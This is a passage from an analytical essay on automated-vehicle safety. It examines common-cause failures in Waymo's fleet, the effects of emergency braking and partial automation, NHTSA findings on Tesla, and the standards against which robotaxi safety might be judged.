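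A closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next car that reaches it, which may explain why seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May. Human drivers sometimes follow each other into a closed lane too, but a fleet has an advantage if its cars share what they detect. The first car could report the closure as soon as it detected cones or workers around it, and the company could send the others another way, but only if the first car recognised its mistake.

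### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a widespread power cut hit San Francisco. Hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled and blocked traffic across the city, according to the newsletter writer junkoyoshidaparis in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* This case comes closest to the lopsided pattern in the formula's example, because one event affected many cars within hours.

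Koopman told junkoyoshidaparis that companies must plan for every traffic light going out at once, as well as making sure a car can stop at a single dead light. If 98% of 1,000 cars handled such an event correctly, 20 would still be in trouble. He also warned that identical computer drivers all react the same way in an emergency, whereas people's reactions vary. If that shared reaction is wrong, engineers call the result a common-cause failure.

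These two points make an average success rate such as 98% hard to interpret. It could mean that about 20 of the 1,000 cars stall in every power cut, or that all 1,000 cope with 49 power cuts and stall in the fiftieth. A city could easily manage 20 stalled cars, but 1,000 stalling at once might bring its streets to a halt.

Remote help can become a shared weakness in the same way. Suppose 500 cars ask for help at once, and 25 assistants each need a minute per car. The last car waits 20 minutes and may then meet another dark traffic light at the next junction. A company that hires enough staff for ordinary days will have far too few when every car needs help for the same reason.

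Stopping may well be the right choice for a single car that can't interpret its situation, but the harm grows as more cars stop and leave less room for traffic to get past. A stopping rule based only on each car's own surroundings can therefore be wrong for a fleet even if it is right for one car.

Koopman called the power cut a warning for San Francisco's next major earthquake and proposed a full rehearsal there. American airports already have to hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years, which can reveal mistakes such as a wrong telephone number for a hospital. A rehearsal in San Francisco could show how many cars stall together and how long it takes to move them, which testing cars one at a time cannot.

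### Correcting every car at once

The main counterargument is that a company can find a shared error once and correct it in every car. Waymo's school-bus correction reached all 3,067 affected cars 18 days after the company decided to send it out. Human drivers can't be corrected this way. A campaign against drunk driving has to persuade each driver separately, and new teenagers start driving every year.

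How quickly a correction arrives matters less than whether it works. Suppose an error injures one person a week across the fleet. A complete correction after eight weeks limits the total to eight injuries. If the correction arrives after one week but prevents only half of the failures, the error injures another 26 people over the following year.

The school-bus correction was incomplete, though it may have helped a lot. The freeway record is harder to interpret. The filings list 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The similar totals suggest little improvement, but the spring filing mentions other events without counting them, Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that time, and the fleet was larger by the autumn. A proper comparison would need the number of closures the cars passed correctly in each period.

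Both corrections may have fallen short because incidents that look the same can have different causes, and fixing one cause leaves the others in place. The school-bus violations of September and January had different causes. On freeways, some cars missed signs at a ramp and others drove between cones.

The system that delivers corrections to every car can also deliver new errors, as it did with the August 2025 release. Companies can limit this risk by updating a few cars first and watching them. But Waymo's first known school-bus violation came after the release had reached most of the fleet, so a gradual rollout had not caught the fault. Gradual rollouts also delay corrections. While Waymo installed its school-bus update over 12 days in November, cars still waiting for it could keep passing buses.

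Withdrawing the cars from roads where they make an error is more dependable than correcting the error. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, and a company can order its whole fleet off freeways in a day. Regulators have no comparable power over human drivers, whose licences they must suspend one at a time.

The reply is strongest for errors that cause incidents gradually, as the school-bus error did, because the company can learn from the first few incidents and prevent the rest. It is much weaker for a power cut or an earthquake. If 450 cars fail in one evening, the company can learn from the failures only in time to prevent a repeat.

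### When a violation without injury is a warning

The school-bus and freeway errors have added little or nothing to Waymo's injury record, so the harm so far does not count heavily against the argument. They could still be signs of worse to come. Let *V* be the number of violations a year, *h* the chance that someone is in the car's path during a violation, and *f* the chance that the car then fails to avoid them. The expected number of people hit each year is

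*V* · *h* · *f*

If there are 100 violations a year and *h* is 5%, one person is hit every 20 years when *f* is 1%, and five people are hit every two years when *f* is 50%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how the same number of violations can be a nuisance or an emergency, depending on *f*.

Waymo argues that *f* is small around school buses because the cars' sensors and ability to avoid people remained fully functional while they passed. This is plausible, because the original error was about right of way, and a car that makes that mistake can still see a child and brake. In the first known violation, the car had also braked to 5 miles per hour. But *h* is not negligible. Claims Journal reports that in one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. A child who runs out from behind a bus may also leave too little time for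 any driver to stop.

Working sensors do not prevent every collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation into the collision. The reported facts do not include a stopped school bus, so the collision can't be used to estimate *f* for school-bus violations.

Freeway closures are more worrying because the mistake that causes the violation may also make a collision more likely. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone has less reason to expect workers in it. The filing also describes cars driving through these zones "at speed". A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in less than half a metre from 5 miles per hour, but needs about 60 metres from 65. California's regulator called the incursions a hazard, citing the presence of workers, vehicles and equipment.

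A run of violations without injury gives little reassurance by itself. School districts in Austin and Atlanta together recorded about 30 school-bus violations. Even if none injured anyone, the chance of an injury per violation could still be as high as 10%, by the same reasoning as for a fleet with no deaths. Shared errors raise this upper bound. The 13 freeway incidents of the spring happened on only three days. If incidents on the same day count as one test, because the cars met similar conditions, the upper bound is 63%.

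Violations that continue after a correction are also evidence of how well the company can diagnose its own errors. The reply about fleet-wide correction holds only if a company understands a fault well enough to remove it, and errors that have not yet hurt anyone are a chance to check this before someone is hurt. NHTSA's inquiry could show how well Waymo understood its school-bus fault. If most of the later violations came from wrong answers by remote staff, the software correction may have worked, and Waymo's remaining problem would be human lapses. If they came from the same misjudgement about blocking the bus, there would be less reason to trust the company's next correction, including one that follows a death.

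## Systems that a human must supervise

A person at the wheel can catch mistakes that a driverless fleet would repeat in every car, so weak machine judgement should be easiest to tolerate where a human remains responsible for the driving. How well this works depends on whether the human or the machine is the backup.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking scans the road ahead with radar, a camera or both, and brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. It interprets little of the scene and can't judge a gap in traffic or follow an officer's signals. It doesn't intervene on most trips, but it monitors the road continuously.

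The latest large study of its effects is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. PARTS linked equipment records for 98 million American vehicles, from model years 2015 to 2023, to police crash reports from 16 states. The matched records covered 7.7 million vehicles that had crashed between 2016 and 2023.

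The analysts did not know how far each car had driven. As a substitute for mileage, they counted how often other vehicles ran into the back of it, since a car's own emergency braking should have little effect on that. Let *S* be the number of rear-end crashes in which cars of one kind hit the vehicle ahead, and *T* the number in which another vehicle hit them from behind. Then

effectiveness = 1 − (*S*/*T* with the system) / (*S*/*T* without it)

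If cars without the system hit 100 vehicles for every 100 that hit them, and cars with it hit 51, the system's effectiveness is 49%. The analysts also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other differences.

| System | Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | −49.1% | −55.3% | −41.8% |
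| Emergency braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | −8.5% (injury crashes only) | −7.9% | −10.0% |
| Lane-keeping assistance | Running off the road | −5.3% | −9.2% | No clear effect |
| Lane-keeping assistance and lane centring | Running off the road | −4.4% | −10.6% | −12% |

The method would exaggerate the benefit if cars with emergency braking stopped so sharply that more vehicles ran into them. PARTS (2025) checked this in a separate study with mileage data and found that cars with the system were hit from behind no more often per mile than cars without it. Some of the benefit may still come from the human driver, because every car with emergency braking also had a collision warning, and some drivers presumably braked when it sounded.

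Emergency braking was less effective in the dark, in bad weather and on wet or curved roads. The pedestrian version was much less effective than the ordinary one, and plausibly reduced injury crashes by anywhere from 4% to 13%. PARTS suggests that emergency braking prevents a smaller share of the most serious rear-end crashes because these can involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the system is not designed to handle. It may therefore help least with some of the lapses that cause fatal crashes.

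Even so, emergency braking fits the claim about consistency well. Let *h* be how often the human fails to brake in time, and *q* the chance that the system then fails too. The number of crashes is

*h* × *q*

For rear-end crashes, *q* is about 0.51. A backup that misses half of all hazards still cuts crashes by half, although a driver who missed that many would soon crash. The backup adds to the human's competence without replacing it, so it needs no skill at ordinary driving. It can also wait until a collision is almost certain, which limits needless braking.

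However, the driver and emergency braking can fail for the same reason. Darkness and rain make it harder for a person to see a stopped car and also make emergency braking less effective, so the backup is weaker in some of the conditions where people need it most.

### The supervision paradox

Partial automation reverses these roles. The software steers and controls the speed continuously, while the human watches for its mistakes. A driver who sees a mistake every few minutes stays alert, but after months without one, watching starts to seem pointless. This is the supervision paradox, in which a more reliable system can make its human supervisor less reliable.

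Let *f* be the number of system failures per million miles that would cause harm if nobody stepped in, and *m* the probability that the human misses one. Then

harmful events per million miles = *f* × *m*

An automated driver that fails a tenth as often is no safer if the human supervising it becomes ten times as likely to miss each failure. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year.

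| Failures per million miles | Time between failures | Chance that the driver misses one | Harmful events per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 0.1% | 1 |
| 100 | 10 months | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 8 years | 20% | 2 |
| 1 | 83 years | 60% | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 830 years | 100% | 0.1 |

Improving the system from 1,000 failures to 100 doesn't reduce the harm in this example, and the next improvement doubles it. But harmful events can't outnumber failures, because *m* can't exceed 1, so a system that almost never fails is safe even if nobody watches it. The danger is greatest when the system is reliable enough that the driver stops paying attention but still fails too often to go unsupervised.

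A driver's own experience is a poor guide to when that point has passed. By the rule used earlier for fleets without a death, a year of 12,000 miles without a failure is compatible with a rate as high as 3/12,000, or 250 failures per million miles. Someone who stops watching after such a year could be trusting a system that fails three times a year on average.

The model leaves out one benefit of partial automation. People also look at their phones when driving without automation, and a car that stays in its lane during a glance is safer than one that drifts. Partial automation could therefore reduce crashes even if it made people less attentive.

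### How well people supervise

Research supports the idea that drivers' attention depends on what they expect. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, summarise earlier simulator experiments and analyses of real collisions. Drivers who did not expect a crash intervened late or failed to avoid it, while drivers who knew that hazards were likely paid less attention to other tasks. The model assumes this pattern, but these findings do not show how quickly *m* rises as failures become rarer.

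Xiang and colleagues also studied minor failures in 277 clips from videos that drivers had posted online. Each clip showed about 20 seconds before a failure and 10 seconds after it began. In 118 clips, the car made a risky lane change or took the wrong branch at a fork. In 85 it did not keep steadily to its lane, in 55 it braked in an emergency, and in 19 it broke a traffic rule. More than 400 people then took part in an online study of how risky such scenes looked and how they would respond. The researchers report that two-thirds of the participants did not recognise the danger before the failure.

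This does not measure *m*. The participants were watching a screen, so they could not feel the car move or take the wheel, and a real driver may notice a failure in time once it has begun. But the participants had been asked to assess the scene, whereas a real supervisor may be distracted.

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites several studies on real roads in which drivers using partial automation did other tasks more often than when driving manually, and looked away from the road more often and for longer. In another study it cites, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise, General Motors' partial automation, than when driving manually in similar conditions. The software may drive more smoothly than people do while making them less ready to take over.

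### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), used insurance claims to study whether partial automation prevents crashes. In an early bulletin, HLDI credited Nissan's ProPILOT Assist with doing so. But its larger 2021 analysis, as Cicchino describes it, found no such benefit. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without it, and adding partial automation brought no further reduction.

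In HLDI's study of BMWs, emergency braking reduced these claims by 13% on its own and by 25% with adaptive cruise control. Adding lane centring, which completes the partial automation, again made no difference. The apparent gain from cruise control may have come from better emergency braking. Cicchino found that emergency braking in BMWs with adaptive cruise control used a camera as well as radar and worked over a wider range of speeds.

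Insurance claims could easily hide a real benefit. IIHS points out that claims do not show the type of road or whether the system was on, and that they include many low-speed collisions that partial automation could not have prevented. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states to study crashes on freeways and similar roads, where people use these systems most. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and compared cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the corresponding crash-avoidance system. A ratio below 1 means fewer crashes with partial automation.

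| Cars and type of crash | Ratio on freeways (95% interval) | Ratio on roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

On freeways, cars with Nissan's system had these crashes about a quarter less often than cars without it. But the difference was even larger on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have the system on, so something else must explain at least part of it. Buyers who chose the option may have been more careful, or their cars may have had better headlights. The gap in lane departures was widest after dark, which fits the headlight explanation.

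These results don't rule out a modest benefit, because a system can only prevent crashes while it is on. Owners who used Super Cruise had it on for an average of 40% of their miles on suitable roads. At that level of use, a system that prevented a quarter of crashes while on would reduce total crashes on those roads by only about 10%, which Cicchino's study could easily have missed. The systems she studied are also early designs.

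Partial automation could prevent only a small share of crashes across all roads. Cicchino reports that only 6% of police-reported American crashes in 2021 were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, even a perfect system would prevent only about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

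PARTS's results for lane centring support the same conclusion. Cars that could steer continuously ran off the road about as often as cars that only made brief corrections when they drifted. So far, the evidence of a safety benefit is much clearer for systems that back up a human driver than for systems that drive under human supervision.

### Federal findings on Tesla's systems

The most detailed official evidence on poor supervision concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control with automatic steering. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation of the system, it warned that Autopilot might be undermining "the effectiveness of the driver's supervision" (NHTSA, 2024). The agency reviewed 956 crashes from before August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and found a pattern of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen.

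NHTSA looked for trends in 467 of these crashes. According to InsideEVs, one group were frontal collisions in which an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In its closing report, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that drivers could use Autopilot widely but that the system did too little to keep them engaged, which left a "critical safety gap" between what they expected of it and what it could do.

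Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the driver warnings. NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024 but opened another into whether the recall had worked. Quartz reports that cars with the new software had crashed and that the agency's early tests had raised concerns.

Two later investigations concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), which can also drive on city streets. In the one on poor visibility, NHTSA wrote in July 2026 that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A warning just before impact helps little, because a car at 65 miles per hour covers about 29 metres every second. NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

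In October 2025, NHTSA opened the other investigation, which covers traffic violations in an estimated 2.88 million vehicles, after reports that included cars driving through red lights (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). Reports had grown from about 50 to 80 by December, according to EVMagz, with 62 from drivers, 14 from Tesla and 4 from the media. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to supply some of the information it had requested.

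Crashes continue, but the counts do not show how dangerous the systems are without the number of miles driven using them. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, the most in any month, four of them fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was said to be on. Tesla publishes its own comparisons with human driving, but Senator Markey's office (2026), in a June letter to NHTSA, alleges "serious statistical problems" in its FSD figures.

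A crash can also involve the system even if the system didn't cause it. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Partial automation lets the human override the software, which can cause a crash as well as prevent one.

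### Weaknesses a driver can learn

Drivers can prepare for some failures but not others, a difference the simple model ignores. If a car always drifts where the lane markings fade, its driver can learn to take the wheel there. If a failure depends on a slight change in glare, the driver can't learn when to expect it, even if the software would repeat it exactly under identical conditions.

Suppose one car fails 100 times per million miles. Ninety failures happen in places where its driver has learned to expect them, and the driver misses 1% of those. The other ten come without warning, and the driver misses 20%. The total is

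90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.20 = 2.9 harmful events per million miles

A second car fails only 20 times per million miles, but always unpredictably. If its driver also misses 20% of these failures, four of them cause harm. The first car fails five times as often and still does less harm. Here consistency makes up for weaker judgement in a way that it can't in a driverless car, because the human can learn where the car is weak.

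A software update can undo this learning. Suppose an update halves the first car's failures to 50 per million miles but moves them all to unfamiliar places. If the driver misses 20% of them, harmful events rise from 2.9 to 10 per million miles. They should fall again as the driver learns the new pattern, but only if the failures are frequent and obvious enough for the driver to learn from.

The FSD investigations include both kinds of weakness. EVMagz reports that some of the first traffic violations happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Someone who drives through it every day could learn to take over there, but a visitor could not. Low sun is also predictable, and drivers could take over whenever it shines into the cameras, but only if they knew that glare impairs the system. NHTSA suspects that the drivers who crashed did not know this.

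Emergency braking requires much less of drivers. They don't need to know that it works less well in the dark, because they are already doing the braking themselves. Consistency can therefore best make up for poor judgement when the machine's role is narrow and the human keeps paying attention. A broader role can work too, but only with safeguards that keep the driver watching. Cicchino recommends alerts for drivers who stop paying attention, and says emergency braking should stay on whenever partial automation is in use.

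Tesla has relaxed driver supervision in at least one respect. According to an EVMagz headline, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that an FSD update allows texting in some driving situations. A driver who is texting may fail to compensate for even a system weakness they know well.

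## Whether to compare with the average driver or a careful one

Even perfect crash data could not fully settle whether an automated driver is safe enough, because people disagree about which human drivers it should match. The argument about consistency is based on a comparison with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Sober, attentive drivers are much harder to beat because they don't have those lapses.

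### Four standards for one imagined car

In a hypothetical region, 100 people die in crashes each year, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. Automated cars take over all the driving, and deaths fall to 50, with 35 in vehicles and 15 on foot. But ten of those 15 pedestrians were in plain view, and any attentive driver would have avoided hitting them.

| Standard | What it requires | Does the imagined car meet it? |
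|---|---|---|
| Lower total | Fewer expected deaths than with today's drivers | Yes, 50 instead of 100 |
| Attentive driver | No more harm per mile than sober, attentive people would do | Yes, if lapses cause less than half of today's deaths |
| No avoidable failure | No crash that a careful driver would have prevented | No, because of the ten pedestrians |
| No group worse off | No added risk for any group of road users | Yes for pedestrians as a whole, 15 instead of 20 |

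Suppose 100 people die in crashes when humans drive a given number of miles, and 50 die when the automated car drives the same miles. If lapses cause 30% of the 100 deaths, attentive people would have 70, so the car is safer than they are. If lapses cause 60%, attentive people would have 40, and the car is less safe. The car can be safer than attentive people on average even if it hits ten pedestrians whom none of them would have hit, provided it avoids enough of the crashes that they can't.

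Whether any group is worse off depends on how the deaths are distributed. If 25 people died in vehicles and 25 on foot, the total would still be 50, but walking would have become more dangerous. It also depends on how finely we divide people. Pedestrians in dark coats might be worse off even if pedestrians as a whole are not, and if the groups are small enough, almost any car will make at least one of them worse off. Careful drivers are also a group, and a car only as safe as the average driver would put them at greater risk.

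Consistency makes up for weak judgement only if the standard is less total harm than human drivers cause. A machine that is always somewhat more dangerous than an attentive human can still be safer than the average driver, but consistency can't make it safer than the attentive one.

### The case for deploying early

The best-known defence of the lower-total standard is a report from the research institute RAND, *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* (Kalra and Groves, 2017). It compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The comparison covered 500 scenarios, which differed in how the cars were introduced, adopted and improved.

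Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that the 10% policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths in any condition the researchers explored. The totals were similar in some conditions, but in others waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

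Most of those lives can't come from the initial 10% improvement in safety. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites about 35,200 deaths on American roads in 2015. At that rate, 1.06 million people would die over 30 years. Cars that stayed 10% safer would save about 106,000 of them, even if they drove every mile from the first day. To save half a million, the cars would have to become much safer later, and the case for deploying them early depends on the assumption that they improve faster once they are on the road.

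Companies find faults to fix once their cars carry the public. But in Koopman's scenario with a long list of faults, fixing everything found in a billion miles made a car only 1% safer. Companies can also learn from simulation, or from test cars with a person at the wheel, with less risk to the public.

Early deployment could slow progress if a bad crash turned people against the technology. Suppose 40,000 people die each year, and cars that are 10% safer drive a tenth of all miles, saving 400 lives a year. Later, cars that are 90% safer drive half of all miles and save 18,000 a year. If a backlash against the early cars delayed the later ones by a year, it would cancel 45 years of the early benefit, while bringing the later cars forward by a year would add the same amount. Cruise's withdrawal after the San Francisco crash shows that one serious failure can stop a company, but Waymo went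 on expanding.

A regulator would also struggle to tell that a car was 10% safer. If human drivers would have *N* deaths over some distance, chance alone typically moves the count by about √*N*. For a 10% reduction to stand out at the usual 95% level,

0.1*N* ≥ 1.645√*N*

which requires *N* to be about 271. At 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes some 26.5 billion miles, or 138 years at Waymo's pace in early 2026, and the test would still miss a real 10% improvement about half the time. Injury crashes are common enough to reach 271 in about 72 million miles at Waymo's human benchmark. But the choice of benchmark can change the human rate by far more than 10%, so a small advantage could easily be an error in the comparison.

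People use medical trials to argue both for and against adopting automated cars quickly. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who argues for rapid adoption by comparing it to a trial that doctors end early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Schneier also quotes an author of a book on automated driving, who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial that had caused as many deaths as automated cars have. A commenter, Gorgasal, replied that researchers stop a trial when more people die with the treatment than without it, which is the lower-total standard. The analogy is weakest for pedestrians and others outside the car, because they haven't agreed to take part as patients in a drug trial do.

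### Why a lower total may not be enough

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that acceptable safety requires more than a lower net risk than human drivers. One reason is that a car can reduce total risk by moving risk from some people to others. Another is that negligent driving is still negligent even if the car is safe on average.

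Koopman illustrates the transfer of risk in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* with robotaxis that never kill their wealthy passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. In 2022, 7,522 of the roughly 40,000 people killed on American roads were pedestrians. If pedestrian deaths tripled and all others disappeared, the total would fall by 44%, to 22,566. Pedestrian deaths could rise to about five times their 2022 number before the total matched that year's.

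Koopman thinks any single weighted score invites bad trade-offs, even one that counts a pedestrian's death as worse than a passenger's. A company that saved one passenger could claim to have earned the right to run a certain number of red lights. He would instead require a car to meet every one of several thresholds. It should do no more statistical harm than comparable human-driven vehicles, avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver, add no substantial risk to an identifiable group and do nothing for which a person could lose their licence. Once a car meets every threshold, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

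The licence test captures the common intuition that a man who runs down a pedestrian in plain view isn't excused by the fact that he never drinks. But the test is hard to apply to a fleet, as Koopman acknowledges, because thousands of vehicles share what is in effect one driver. Waymo's vehicles drive 16 million miles a month, about as much as 16,000 people. If a regulator banned the fleet after the same number of offences as would get one person banned, it could ban a driver that offends thousands of times less often per mile than that person.

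Koopman also imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old, with quick reactions but a poor sense of when a situation might turn dangerous. Such a fleet might have no specific defect that would justify a recall, yet the roads could become more dangerous because most of the drivers it replaced were more mature. This fleet resembles the automated driver in the argument about consistency, except that teenagers' crash records also reflect phone use, drinking and late nights. A machine with a teenager's judgement and none of those lapses would be safer than Koopman's fleet, though not necessarily safer than an experienced adult.

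The main problem with firm thresholds is that they can lead to more deaths than they prevent. Keeping the imagined car off the road until it stops hitting visible pedestrians would protect ten people a year, but 60 others would die in crashes that the car would have prevented. In Koopman's most extreme example, automated cars cut annual deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He predicts that the public would reject this, and he is probably right, but public rejection would not show that 40,000 deaths are better than 10,000.

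Regulators can usually restrict where a flawed car drives instead of banning it or allowing it everywhere. Suppose all ten avoidable deaths happen on streets near schools, where the car also prevents six other deaths. If people drive on those streets and the car drives everywhere else, it saves a net 54 lives a year instead of 50 and no longer causes the avoidable deaths. This works only if the failures are concentrated in places that the company can identify.

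Deaths per mile can also fall without the total number of deaths falling. If cars that are 10% safer make travel so cheap that people cover 11% more miles, about as many people die as before. Koopman would therefore measure harm per person as well, and would count it against robotaxis if they drew passengers away from buses and trains, which are safer than cars. A reader of his essay objected that extra trips also have value, since some people could make journeys they couldn't make before.

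### The Santa Monica collision

A collision on 23 January 2026 made the choice between an attentive driver and a careful one a practical question. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car was passing a queue of five vehicles near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle, crossed quickly in front of it and came out from behind a large SUV into the Waymo car's path. The car hit her and she fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had been travelling at 17 miles per hour in a 25-mile-an-hour school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone.

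Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) defends the car on the grounds that it detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 miles per hour before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. That impact would have had more than five times the energy, because energy grows with the square of speed.

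Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison begins only when the child appears, so it leaves out whether the car should already have been going more slowly. Children often step out from between cars when parents are dropping them off, and a careful driver would expect this. Koopman told Axios for *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

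Waymo's own figures suggest that the car would have stopped just short of the girl if it had been driving slightly slower, at the 15 mile per hour limit of the zone it had just left, and had braked equally hard from the same point. The distance a car needs to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between their squares. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour, as the car did, takes 17² − 6², or 253 units of distance. Stopping from 15 takes 15², or 225 of the same units.

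A slower human could have stopped too. Assume that an attentive person takes one second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. For that person to hit the girl at 14 miles per hour after approaching at 17, she must have appeared about 8.9 metres ahead. At 13 miles per hour, the same person would have stopped in 8.2 metres. Reacting late at 13 therefore beats reacting early at 17. (The calculation is rough, since a slower car would also have reached the girl at a different moment.)

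The same assumptions also give Waymo some support. A person driving at the speed limit of 25 miles per hour would have travelled 11 metres before braking, and so would have hit the girl at full speed. William Riggs, an academic who studies automated vehicles, told KQED for *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. The car probably did better than an average driver would have. If Waymo's model is right, it also did better than an attentive driver would have at the same speed, but it may still have done worse than a careful one.

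Hindsight makes almost any speed look too high after a crash. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay by an advocate of automated driving, warns that if every crash counts as proof of too little caution, no automated car can be cleared. Companies might then avoid complicated streets and serve only wide, empty boulevards after midnight. But the essay argues that hindsight does not explain the criticism in this case, because the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles were all visible in advance. It proposes setting firm rules beforehand for places where the hazards are this obvious. For crashes elsewhere, it proposes full disclosure, with no presumption that the car was at fault.

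In June 2026 Waymo introduced a model of human driving that it calls a "careful, competent human driver benchmark for collision avoidance" (Waymo, 2026). The model could address Koopman's objection only if it simulated the driver's choice of speed when approaching the school.

Both federal investigations appear still to be open. NHTSA opened its case on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time and whether it kept to posted limits. NHTSA later asked how Waymo's cars recognise school zones and groups of children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions without the answers. Claims Journal mentioned the NHTSA case on 9 November but gave no outcome. The NTSB published preliminary facts on 3 March and has not yet determined a probable cause.

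### Why people demand so much safety

Surveys suggest that most people would reject a car only slightly better than the average driver. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 participants in total. They asked some participants how safe a self-driving car would have to be for them to ride in it, and asked others the same about a human ride-hail driver.

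In the first study, with 1,745 Americans, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Participants' median estimate was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who thought they were safer drivers wanted the car to be safer too.

Some of this confidence is justified, since about six in ten drivers in the Zendrive data had a below-average collision rate. But a driver who is 66% better than average would be close to the best tenth, so half of the participants can't be that good. In the second study, 896 people estimated their rank, which removed the ambiguity. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

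The third study tested whether this overconfidence causes the high demands. The researchers told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. These participants' average self-rating fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not measurably change. Across all participants, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

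Overconfidence therefore can't be the whole explanation. Shariff and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person. They count this as a bias too, but parts of it seem reasonable. A passenger can ask a human driver to slow down, and the driver also risks being hurt in a crash. A software update can suddenly change how safely a machine drives. Respondents may also have doubted the survey's premise that the two drivers were equally safe, and anyone who doubts it has good reason to ask for a safety margin.

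Other preferences are harder to defend. In an experiment that Shariff and colleagues describe, people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing over one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If failure and harm are equally bad, they accepted nearly double the total risk, 2% instead of 1.01%, apparently because they resented harm from something meant to protect them. Someone who rejected the imagined car only because a machine would cause the ten deaths would be making a similar choice.

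It also matters whether people are choosing for themselves or for others. A careful driver who refuses to ride in a car of average safety is protecting herself, and she may be right. But Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most drivers want self-driving cars to be safer than they believe their own driving to be before the cars are allowed on public roads. If the law followed that preference, it would also keep the cars from people who now drive drunk or exhausted, and some of the harm would fall on the people those drivers hit.

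All of these answers are about hypothetical cars. Shariff and colleagues note that passengers often go quickly from nervous to comfortable, and sometimes come to trust the car too much.

### What the law requires

Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, looks for a behaviour or design fault that it can link to a pattern of harm, and has not historically weighed a vehicle's net risk against that of human drivers. A car that is safe on average can therefore still be recalled for an identifiable fault, as in Waymo's recall over school buses. This approach also leaves a gap, because a car with an unusually high crash rate may never be recalled if it has no identifiable fault.

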